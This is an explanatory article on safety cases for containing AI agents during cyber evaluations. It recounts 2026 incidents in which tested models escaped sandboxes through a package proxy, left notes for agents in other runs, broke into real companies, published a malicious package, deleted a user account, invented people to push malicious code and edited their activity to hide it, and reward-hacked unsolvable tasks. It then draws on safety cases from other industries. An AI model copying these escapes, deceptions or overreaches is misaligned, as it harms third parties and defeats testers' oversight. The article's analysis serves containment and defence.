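# Safety cases for containing AI systems during testing

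## What is a containment safety case, and why does AI testing need one?

A safety case is a written, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A containment safety case addresses only whether an AI model under test can affect anything outside the boundary the testers have set, including the open internet and production systems (live systems that real users or organisations depend on). Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries have written safety cases for decades, and "assurance case" is the broader term for the same kind of argument about any property. Safety cases for AI testing are recent, and the need for them became pressing in the summer of 2026, when models from more than one developer got into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability.

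### Agents, evaluations and sandboxes

Most of the systems in question are agents. A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in software, known as scaffolding, that reads the text, runs any command it contains, hands back the result and asks for the next step. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cyber-defence agencies, defines agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on their own in service of a specified goal. (The agencies write "super intelligence agents" for what most of the field calls AI agents.)

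An evaluation is a test in which someone gives such a system an input and grades what it does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with defined success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a transcript as the complete record of a trial. The evaluation harness is the infrastructure that supplies instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly to include the controls and monitoring that constrain an agent during the test. The broader sense suits containment better because recording and grading an agent's actions does not restrict them.

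Cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, are often capture-the-flag exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), testers give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that secret information (the "flag") is on another machine on the network, and leave it to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find.

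Testers run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains AISI's published design, in which the model runs outside the sandbox and the evaluation software passes the model's commands into it.

A sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated group of programs that shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. The difference matters for security because a program inside a container can use a flaw in the shared kernel to reach the host. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist's commentary on one of the 2026 incidents, says that "Containers don't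 contain." Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026), a bulletin for software testers, recommends small virtual machines for untrusted code that agents write. AISI's toolkit has plugins for both, and AISI intends the virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

Neither choice determines what the sandbox may connect to. AISI therefore classifies isolation along separate axes: tooling (which tools the model may use), host (whether it can break into the underlying computer) and network (which outside systems it can contact). A virtual machine with an unrestricted internet connection may protect the host very well while providing no network isolation. An egress control, which is a rule on which outbound connections are allowed, helps with this when it is enforced somewhere the model cannot change it.

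### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives are what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments explain why the objectives hold. The evidence, such as test results, records and analyses, supports the arguments' claims. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument is valid.

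Suppose a family wants to leave a dog in the back garden for an afternoon. Their objective is to keep the dog from reaching the road. Their argument is that a dog can leave only over the fence, under it, through it or by the gate, and that this dog can do none of these. For evidence, they compared the fence's height with the highest jump anyone has seen the dog make, checked the boundary that morning for gaps and loose soil, and tested the gate latch. The scope is limited to this dog, garden and afternoon, and assumes that nobody else uses the gate.

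A checklist for the same garden might include a standing fence, a fitted latch and a full water bowl. The dog could still escape with every item ticked, because the checklist doesn't explain how those items keep it in. A test report might record that the dog stayed in the garden for an hour on Sunday, which is useful evidence, but the dog may have been asleep. The family's case gives the reasoning that leads from such facts to the conclusion. Writing that reasoning down lets a neighbour challenge it, perhaps by pointing out that a delivery driver comes most afternoons and never shuts the gate. A defeater is a specific reason like this to doubt a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence.

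Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer who shows that a design follows a standard, or that a team tested it with the best available techniques, must also explain why that makes the system safe enough. The system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

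Their illustrative sketch for a deployed AI system shows how specific the parts can be. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Its scope allows for some improvement in the system's abilities after release, and the developer has to write a new case once the system exceeds that allowance. The scope of a containment case would have to cover the model version, the sandbox configuration and the available tools, and a change to any of these would mean revisiting the argument.

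Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review well. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Why a test can be more dangerous than a release

A single run of a capable agent can be riskier in testing than in deployment, even though testing is meant to be the safer stage. This may not hold for total risk over a year, because a released model meets far more people, some of them malicious. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) compares the two situations and finds that controls designed for deployment may need to be arranged differently during evaluation.

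One difference is that the developer knows less about the model during testing than at release. After a new round of training, nobody knows quite what the model can do, and the test is meant to find out. Controls that were strong enough for the previous model may be too weak for this one. By release, the developer at least has the test results. AISI had this problem with its own procedures. In its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 after agents in one of its evaluations took action against real people, AISI wrote that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

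Testers also deliberately switch off safeguards. Developers usually release a model with classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous uses. OpenAI (2026), the developer of the GPT models, runs its hardest cyber evaluation without them to estimate the model's maximal capability. If the filters stayed on, a failed attempt might show only that a filter had blocked it, and reveal little about what the model could do for someone who had found a way round the filters. But switching them off removes a barrier that would protect the outside world in ordinary use. Anthropic accepts that testing without the release safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents.

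"Safeguards off" can mean several things, and a safety case needs to specify which. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents ran without classifiers or the usual misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. OpenAI's models also ran without classifiers and were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks.

Testing limits the safety arguments a developer can use. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases for present systems to rest on inability, meaning that the model is too weak to cause catastrophic harm even if it tries. For more dangerous systems, a developer could argue that safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its capabilities for harm. But someone about to measure a model's hacking ability can hardly assume the model lacks it, and has just removed many of the safeguards. The safety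 case then depends mostly on how well the test environment contains the model.

Agents also search for ways to succeed within a single run. They can form a new plan, try another tool, write new code or hand part of the work to another agent. In conventional software testing, as Lu points out, a program that fails a test does not redesign its own strategy during the test to get a better score. A developer changes the program and runs it again. The harness for an agent often specifies the result but not the method, so repeated attempts create pressure towards any path that succeeds. When the intended route is blocked, a connection to the real internet becomes useful for improving the score.

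An AI model's unexpected way of completing a task is sometimes harmless. Anthropic describes a Claude model that failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result. In a cyber evaluation, the same persistence leads a model to probe the network. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to design their controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

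### Four ways out

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the incidents of 2026 as alike. He noted that OpenAI's agents found a path out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta had an accidental internet connection, and AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. For a safety case, it helps to separate out one more route, through a service that the testers permit and that has wider access than the sandbox does.

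A sandbox escape occurs when a model crosses a sandbox boundary by exploiting a flaw in it or in a service it relies on. To rule this out, a tester has to argue that the boundary would withstand an attacker with the model's skill, including attacks through flaws nobody has discovered yet. Because no inspection can list those flaws, the argument needs support from outside the sandbox, such as an outer boundary, which is a second, independently enforced limit that should hold when the sandbox fails.

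A model can use an open path without an exploit, because someone has left a connection available by mistake. Anthropic told the Claude models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected. The strength of the sandbox does not matter in such a case. The tester must establish that the configuration in place is the one everybody intended, which people can check before a run begins. Anthropic concluded that carefully validating all internet access paths would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

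Indirect paths arise because agents need outside resources. A coding agent often has to install software packages, so testers block general internet access but permit one internal service, a package proxy, that fetches packages for the agent. The sandbox can contact only the proxy, but the proxy can contact much more. In OpenAI's test environment, which had this design, models escaped the sandbox along an indirect path by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and then moving through the research network to a machine with internet access. A permitted service that simply forwards what it receives can also create an indirect path, even without a flaw. The safety case therefore has to establish what every permitted service can reach and what it will do at an agent's request. Daily AI in Testing Briefing advises that each such service should require its own authorisation and narrowly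 limited credentials, and should not accept a request merely because it comes from the sandbox.

When testers deliberately give a model internet access, the claim that it cannot reach outside systems is false. AISI gave its agents a live connection so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. It isolated them from its other systems in virtual machines. None of the agents tried to break out, and AISI states that no sandbox escape took place. OpenAI (2026), in a separate account of the same tests, explains that the agents were authorised to attack only a simulated network, and that their instructions did not cover how they could use the open internet. The testers intended to confine attacks to the simulated network, but they did not enforce that limit through network controls.

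A safety case for a test with internet access has to address the test's effects. It would need to justify the access, limit where the model can connect and what it can do, and show that someone can see a run going wrong in time to stop it. AISI now requires teams to actively justify internet access, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its access controls before resuming most of its evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between its own incidents and AISI's. The Claude models ran without cyber safeguards in both, but the connection was accidental in Anthropic's incidents and deliberate in AISI's.

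### Containment, alignment and the theft of weights

Containment concerns what a model's actions can reach, while alignment concerns what the model chooses to do within that reach. Anthropic's July report describes three Claude models that had internet access they should not have had. One recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Another noticed signs that its target was real but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was a simulation. The third stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Containment had failed in all three cases, and the models' conduct determined only the extent of the consequences.

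Anthropic at first described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it granted that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. In an alignment assessment published in September, by which time it had counted four incidents, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The barriers can have been missing and the models can also have behaved badly. But a containment case should hold even if the model behaves badly. AISI concluded from its own incident that containment should not depend on the model choosing to leave its boundaries alone, and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in model safeguards. Clear instructions are still worth having, although they work only if the model is willing to follow them. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained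 which systems were in scope.

Containment, which aims to keep a model's actions inside the test environment, is also different from protecting the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Weight security mostly aims to prevent theft. A test can fail at containment while the weights stay secure. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself out, even though the models had broken into other organisations' systems. In AISI's design, the model runs outside the sandbox, so a command that escapes the sandbox does not carry the weights with it.

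The two jobs overlap where an agent could access its own weights. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to map and restrict the channels an agent could use to communicate or persist without authorisation, especially any that would let it copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. If a copy were running on someone else's computers, it would be outside every boundary the testers had set, and they would be unable to switch it off.

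## How did AI models reach real systems during tests in 2026?

Most of what the public knows about these incidents came out in the two months after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and its findings led to an investigation at Irregular, which had been testing models for several of the large developers. AISI separately caught its own incident in the last week of July. The earliest incident took place in January, but nobody noticed it until August.

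In each case the testers relied on a false assumption about the test environment. A safety case would have required them to state that assumption as a claim, which a reviewer could at least have questioned.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find a software flaw and write a working exploit for it. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, but a research model carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with no direct connection to the internet. The package proxy was OpenAI's own installation of Artifactory, a commercial product.

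OpenAI had assumed that an agent without direct internet access could not reach the internet. But the proxy could make outbound requests, and agents found flaws that let them control where those requests went. OpenAI had also assumed that separate runs were isolated from each other, but many workloads shared one credential for the proxy, which let agents leave files there as well as collect packages. Agents in one run began to write notes for agents in others, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. They needed no exploit to build it, and it made discoveries in one run available to the rest.

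The first note OpenAI has found dates from 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a request for any other agent that might have it. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the proxy, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, almost eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access.

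On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found its agents using the proxy to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had made themselves administrators of the proxy on 26 June, through another flaw, and kept that control until the proxy failed under their traffic late on 4 July.

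The failure triggered an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had brought a rebuilt proxy online, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weak points they knew of. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it a week earlier.

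Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt proxy came online. The repair had fixed particular flaws in the proxy, but isolation still depended on the proxy having no others. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were both available, so its agents already had some relevant training. Later that day they had a new message board, built in a different way.

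On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls correctly blocked the attempt. The agent went through the proxy instead. The sandbox and the outbound controls were separate layers, but agents could bypass both through the proxy.

The agents took an interest in Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production servers, take production credentials and download four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator control across several clusters in under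 13 hours. They used an account at an unnamed storage company and a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal as staging points. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not breached.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which is a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned attacks on its infrastructure that did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. Agents in further ExploitGym runs were carrying out these attacks, in one case with key material that earlier agents had left in the proxy. Before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved, and the two companies worked out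 that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might well have learned of its part in the breach from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's proxy.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. Irregular had built all three exercises involved. Both companies wrongly believed that the test machines were offline, and the prompts described them that way.

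The incident with the most serious impact spanned four of the six runs. Irregular had invented a name for the company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack, but a real organisation had a website under that name. After struggling with the simulated target, Claude found the real organisation and attacked it. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, Claude also deleted a user's account.

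In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a live database. In the third incident, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application.

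Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything.

Anthropic's alignment assessment, published in September, shows that the models got out in different ways, although the company's first account attributed all of this to one misconfiguration. The container running Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet. The research model went through the machines it was meant to attack, which had internet access. All three paths were open, since the exercise was to break into the targets. A tester who checked only whether the agent's own machine could reach the internet might have caught the first path and missed the other two.

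The September assessment also added a fourth incident. The AI agents Anthropic used to search the transcripts in July had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was preparing an outside investigation. In one run, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working, and seven more attempts also failed. It eventually took the same route out as the research model, broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it may process.

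Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about runs that left such signs, provided that the first pass recognised them and Claude correctly judged the conduct of Claude models.

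Incidents this rare are easy to miss, as they occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic reported in August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of one per cent of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. Even a low rate can lead to incidents because evaluators run so many of these exercises. At one incident per 10,000 runs, a series of 5,000 would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one.

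In the same post, the company admitted that its protection had depended mostly on setting up each test environment correctly, with little else behind that, so one wrong setting was enough to let a model reach real systems. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The prompt added no protection, and Anthropic thinks the false statement about internet access may have made matters worse by leading Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

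### AISI's open connection

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's, but the figures are hard to compare because every AISI agent had an open internet connection, whereas Anthropic counted all runs that might have had one.

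In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and sent messages and files to the project's maintainers. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

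AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet only to fetch tools for the authorised attack. The prompt listed several systems as out of scope but set no rule for the rest of the internet. AISI says such rules had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Willison (2026) calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled classifiers. Willison was writing with hindsight, but OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach four days before these runs began.

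In AISI's tests, too, supposedly separate runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, inviting other agents on the same challenge to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's model had left in public view. The messages at AISI passed between runs over the public internet, whereas those at OpenAI had passed through a shared internal service.

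On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days. General security monitoring raised the alert only because the agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, so an agent that drew less attention might have continued for longer.

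### One evaluator, four developers

On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI, another of its customers, that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test that was supposed to be offline. As in Anthropic's case, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model then found and used credentials for the site.

Meta's case became public a week later. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, citing an unnamed source, that it had changed the other company's internal systems.

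Google disclosed a security lapse on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that it had been one of the few developers that had not yet disclosed one. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model got into three companies' systems during tests in May. In one run it guessed passwords until one worked, and in two others it used credentials it had found in public code repositories. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that the company did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. Anthropic had already judged its own models' behaviour at Irregular to be misaligned.

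Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats all the disclosures after 30 July as one underlying issue, arising from a single scenario. In that exercise, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company gain access to a production database. Irregular's engineers had checked that the company's name was not in use, but they missed a little-known domain that used it. Because of this clash, several developers' models attacked the same site. Only one of Anthropic's four incidents involved the clash. The four came from different challenges, but in all of them the model had internet access that nobody had intended.

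Irregular also says that a developer typically wants results within 48 to 72 hours, from thousands of simulations across several models. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late, after hundreds of steps, and in logs that are full of hacking because the tests call for it. Irregular points out that people keep registering new domains, so a fictional name that is safe when an engineer chooses it may belong to a real company by the time someone runs the test. A safety case that relied on the original name check would then no longer hold, even if no one had changed the test environment.

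There may be more incidents than these. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had identified further websites where agents that appear to be OpenAI's had acted without authorisation. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes an episode on a German wiki that OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI had handled this episode as model misalignment, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it promptly. It is unclear whether those agents were being tested at the time. The public record depends partly on how a developer classifies its models' actions, and OpenAI accepts that it needs to expand its disclosure practices for misalignment.

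### The role of unsolvable tasks

Many of the agents that got out were working on tasks they could not finish. OpenAI checked its records for ExploitGym and found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved correctly by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had been looking for the answers online, which researchers call reward hacking, or getting the score without doing the work it is supposed to measure.

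The figures do not prove that impossibility was the cause. A task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents work longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board, so the effect of impossibility is difficult to separate from the effect of working longer.

The other incidents support the same conclusion. The target of Anthropic's research model had shut down automatically after 24 hours, halfway through the task. The early Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target and could not quit. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end the task without penalty if it could show that the environment had failed. The model gave up within four steps every time when the replay started at the moment it discovered that its target was gone. It gave up within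 ten steps only 40 per cent of the time when the replay started later, after it had begun to question whether the internet around it was real. A usable way to quit seems to help most before the agent has started looking for alternatives.

Broken tasks had caused trouble before 2026. OpenAI described an early example in the 2024 system card (the developer's report of test results) for its o1 model. When the target of a capture-the-flag exercise failed to start, the model found a management interface that a misconfiguration had left open, used it to start a new copy of the target and read the flag from there. The model stayed within the test infrastructure, and people mostly treated the episode as a curiosity. By summer 2026, models were also known to act recklessly in pursuit of a goal. Anthropic had seen Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier that year, use low-level access to running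 programs to search for users' credentials.

Solvable tasks would not have prevented every incident. AISI found that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe there was no solution within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. An evaluation meant to find the limit of a model's ability also needs some tasks beyond that limit. Testers can repair broken targets and let agents give up, and Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. But some agents will still get stuck with hours of working time left, and the environment has to contain them while they look for another way to complete the task.

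### The incidents compared

The delays in the table run from the first known contact with an outside system to the point at which someone noticed.

| Incident | Way out | False assumption | Who detected it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | Indirect path through a package proxy, using exploits | An agent without direct internet access has no internet access | Hugging Face disclosed its own breach; OpenAI's monitoring later flagged related attacks on OpenAI's network | OpenAI: 11 days from 8 July, or 54 days from the first internet access on 26 May |
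| Anthropic, first three incidents, from April | Open path at Irregular | The test machines were offline, as the prompt stated | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident, January | Open path at Irregular, through the target machines | The same | Anthropic, collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Internet access granted on purpose | Agents would use the internet only to support the authorised attack | AISI's security team | Up to three days, then one hour to contain |
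| OpenAI at Irregular | Open path | The test was offline and the target's name was fictional | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Unclear |
| Meta at Irregular | Open path | The test was offline | Unclear | Unclear; public by 6 August |
| Google at Irregular, May | Open path | The test was offline and the target's name was fictional | Unclear | Unclear; public on 18 September |

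## How do other safety-critical industries argue that a hazard is contained?

Britain has required safety cases in one hazardous industry after another, usually in response to a disaster. Engineers there have spent about sixty years working out how to argue that a hazard will stay contained, test the barriers around it, and find mistakes in their own reasoning. Much of this carries over to AI testing, except the parts that rely on equipment failing at random.

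### From reactors to infusion pumps

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences for nuclear sites and required safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) describes safety cases as part of a wider move away from detailed rules. Instead of showing that it has met the regulator's technical requirements, a company has to show how its own design meets goals set by the regulator. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that the people who build and run a system are best placed to decide how to make it safe, and detailed rules fall behind when the technology changes quickly.

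A nuclear operator must have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. *Safety cases* (2026), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, says that the operator owns the case and needs the technical ability to understand any part that contractors wrote. The case should explain how the operator will control each hazard before the risk exists. Operators update it whenever they modify the plant, and normally review all of it at least every ten years. That interval suits a reactor but is too long for AI containment, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet less than two days after the company had rebuilt its package proxy.

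The offshore oil industry also adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote the first, that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Cullen saw the safety case mainly as a way to assure the operator that it had been systematic and thorough about its own risks, and only secondarily as a way to satisfy the regulator.

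Offshore operators also have to run a verification scheme. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that an independent competent person must confirm that safety-critical equipment is suitable and remains so for the life of the installation. The operator or owner keeps the legal duty, and according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, the independent person has none under those regulations. Under the same guidance, the safety case also covers equipment more than 500 metres from the platform if the platform's safety depends on it, including other installations connected by pipeline. A package proxy similarly connects an AI test environment to outside systems.

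The King's Cross station fire in 1987 and the Clapham rail crash in 1988 changed how the railway industry assessed risk, but privatisation was just as important. As the industry broke up into separate companies, regulations in 1994 required railway operators to prepare safety cases. The company that controlled the track had to review and approve the cases of the train operators that ran on it. Sujan and colleagues suggest that this may have secured some cooperation between the newly separate companies. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic and Irregular had no comparable document in which one company had to approve the other's statement about internet access.

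In 1996, the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment, and it later required them for ships, aircraft and land systems. A military safety case has to cover the specific use and surroundings of the equipment. The ministry may be the customer, operator, owner and regulator of the same aircraft, and Sujan and colleagues found that it had not always given its staff enough support to fill all these roles.

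The duty is weaker for medical devices. In 2014 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and devices, recommended that makers of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids into patients, submit their evidence as a safety case, but this guidance is not binding. It followed reports of software errors, failed alarms, and pumps that gave too much or too little of a drug. The FDA advises makers to trace every hazardous situation to at least one control, show that the control works in the final design, and argue separately that their list of hazards is complete. Its reviewers then compare the maker's arguments with reports from pumps already in use.

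### Taking a small argument apart

Safety cases did not always contain an explicit argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the requirement to explain how a system's design and tests combine to make it safe to the 1970s, and the practice of breaking that explanation into linked claims to the 1990s. Two notations are now common, and both draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three kinds of element in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more symbols, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines.

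Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate CAE with a small argument of a kind that appears in some nuclear safety cases. Engineers have run random tests on some software and want to rely on the results, so they claim that the test process was sound. Three lower claims support this: that the test oracle (whatever decides if each result is correct) is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the engineers tested the actual software and not some other version. As evidence for the oracle, the engineers offer its extensive validation against the previous version of the system.

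The three lower claims do not establish the top one on their own, because something else might have spoiled the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side claim that the three claims cover every threat to soundness, and the engineers need evidence for that too.

| Part of the argument | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| "The test process is sound" | Claim | Goal |
| "The test oracle is sound" | Subclaim | Sub-goal |
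| Why the three subclaims are enough | Argument | Strategy |
| Records of the oracle's validation | Evidence | Solution |
| "There are no other threats to soundness" | Side claim | A further goal, or an assumption |

GSN also has symbols for context and justification. The UK government (2004) explained them in an annex to the safety case for the Tornado combat aircraft, so that readers could follow the diagrams.

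Whether engineers draw the side claim as a goal or as an assumption, the choice in the last row of the table, matters more than which notation they use. They have to support a goal, but an assumption in GSN is a statement that the writer asks the reader to accept without support. "The test machines are offline" was an assumption in this sense at both Anthropic and Irregular. ONR tells its inspectors to look for a logical argument backed by evidence, and does not prescribe a notation.

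### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

If the requirements have changed since the previous version, the old records of validating the test oracle don't show how it handles the new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an undercutting defeater, because the evidence may be accurate and still fail to support the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test in which the oracle accepted a wrong answer.

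Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to make the search for defeaters systematic. Many steps in safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the higher one likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive if possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are. This usually requires adding a side claim, such as "there are no other routes out", which gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. Early in a design, when nobody can support such a claim yet, the writer adds a placeholder for the missing part and leaves it visibly unsupported.

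They also want writers to ask how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

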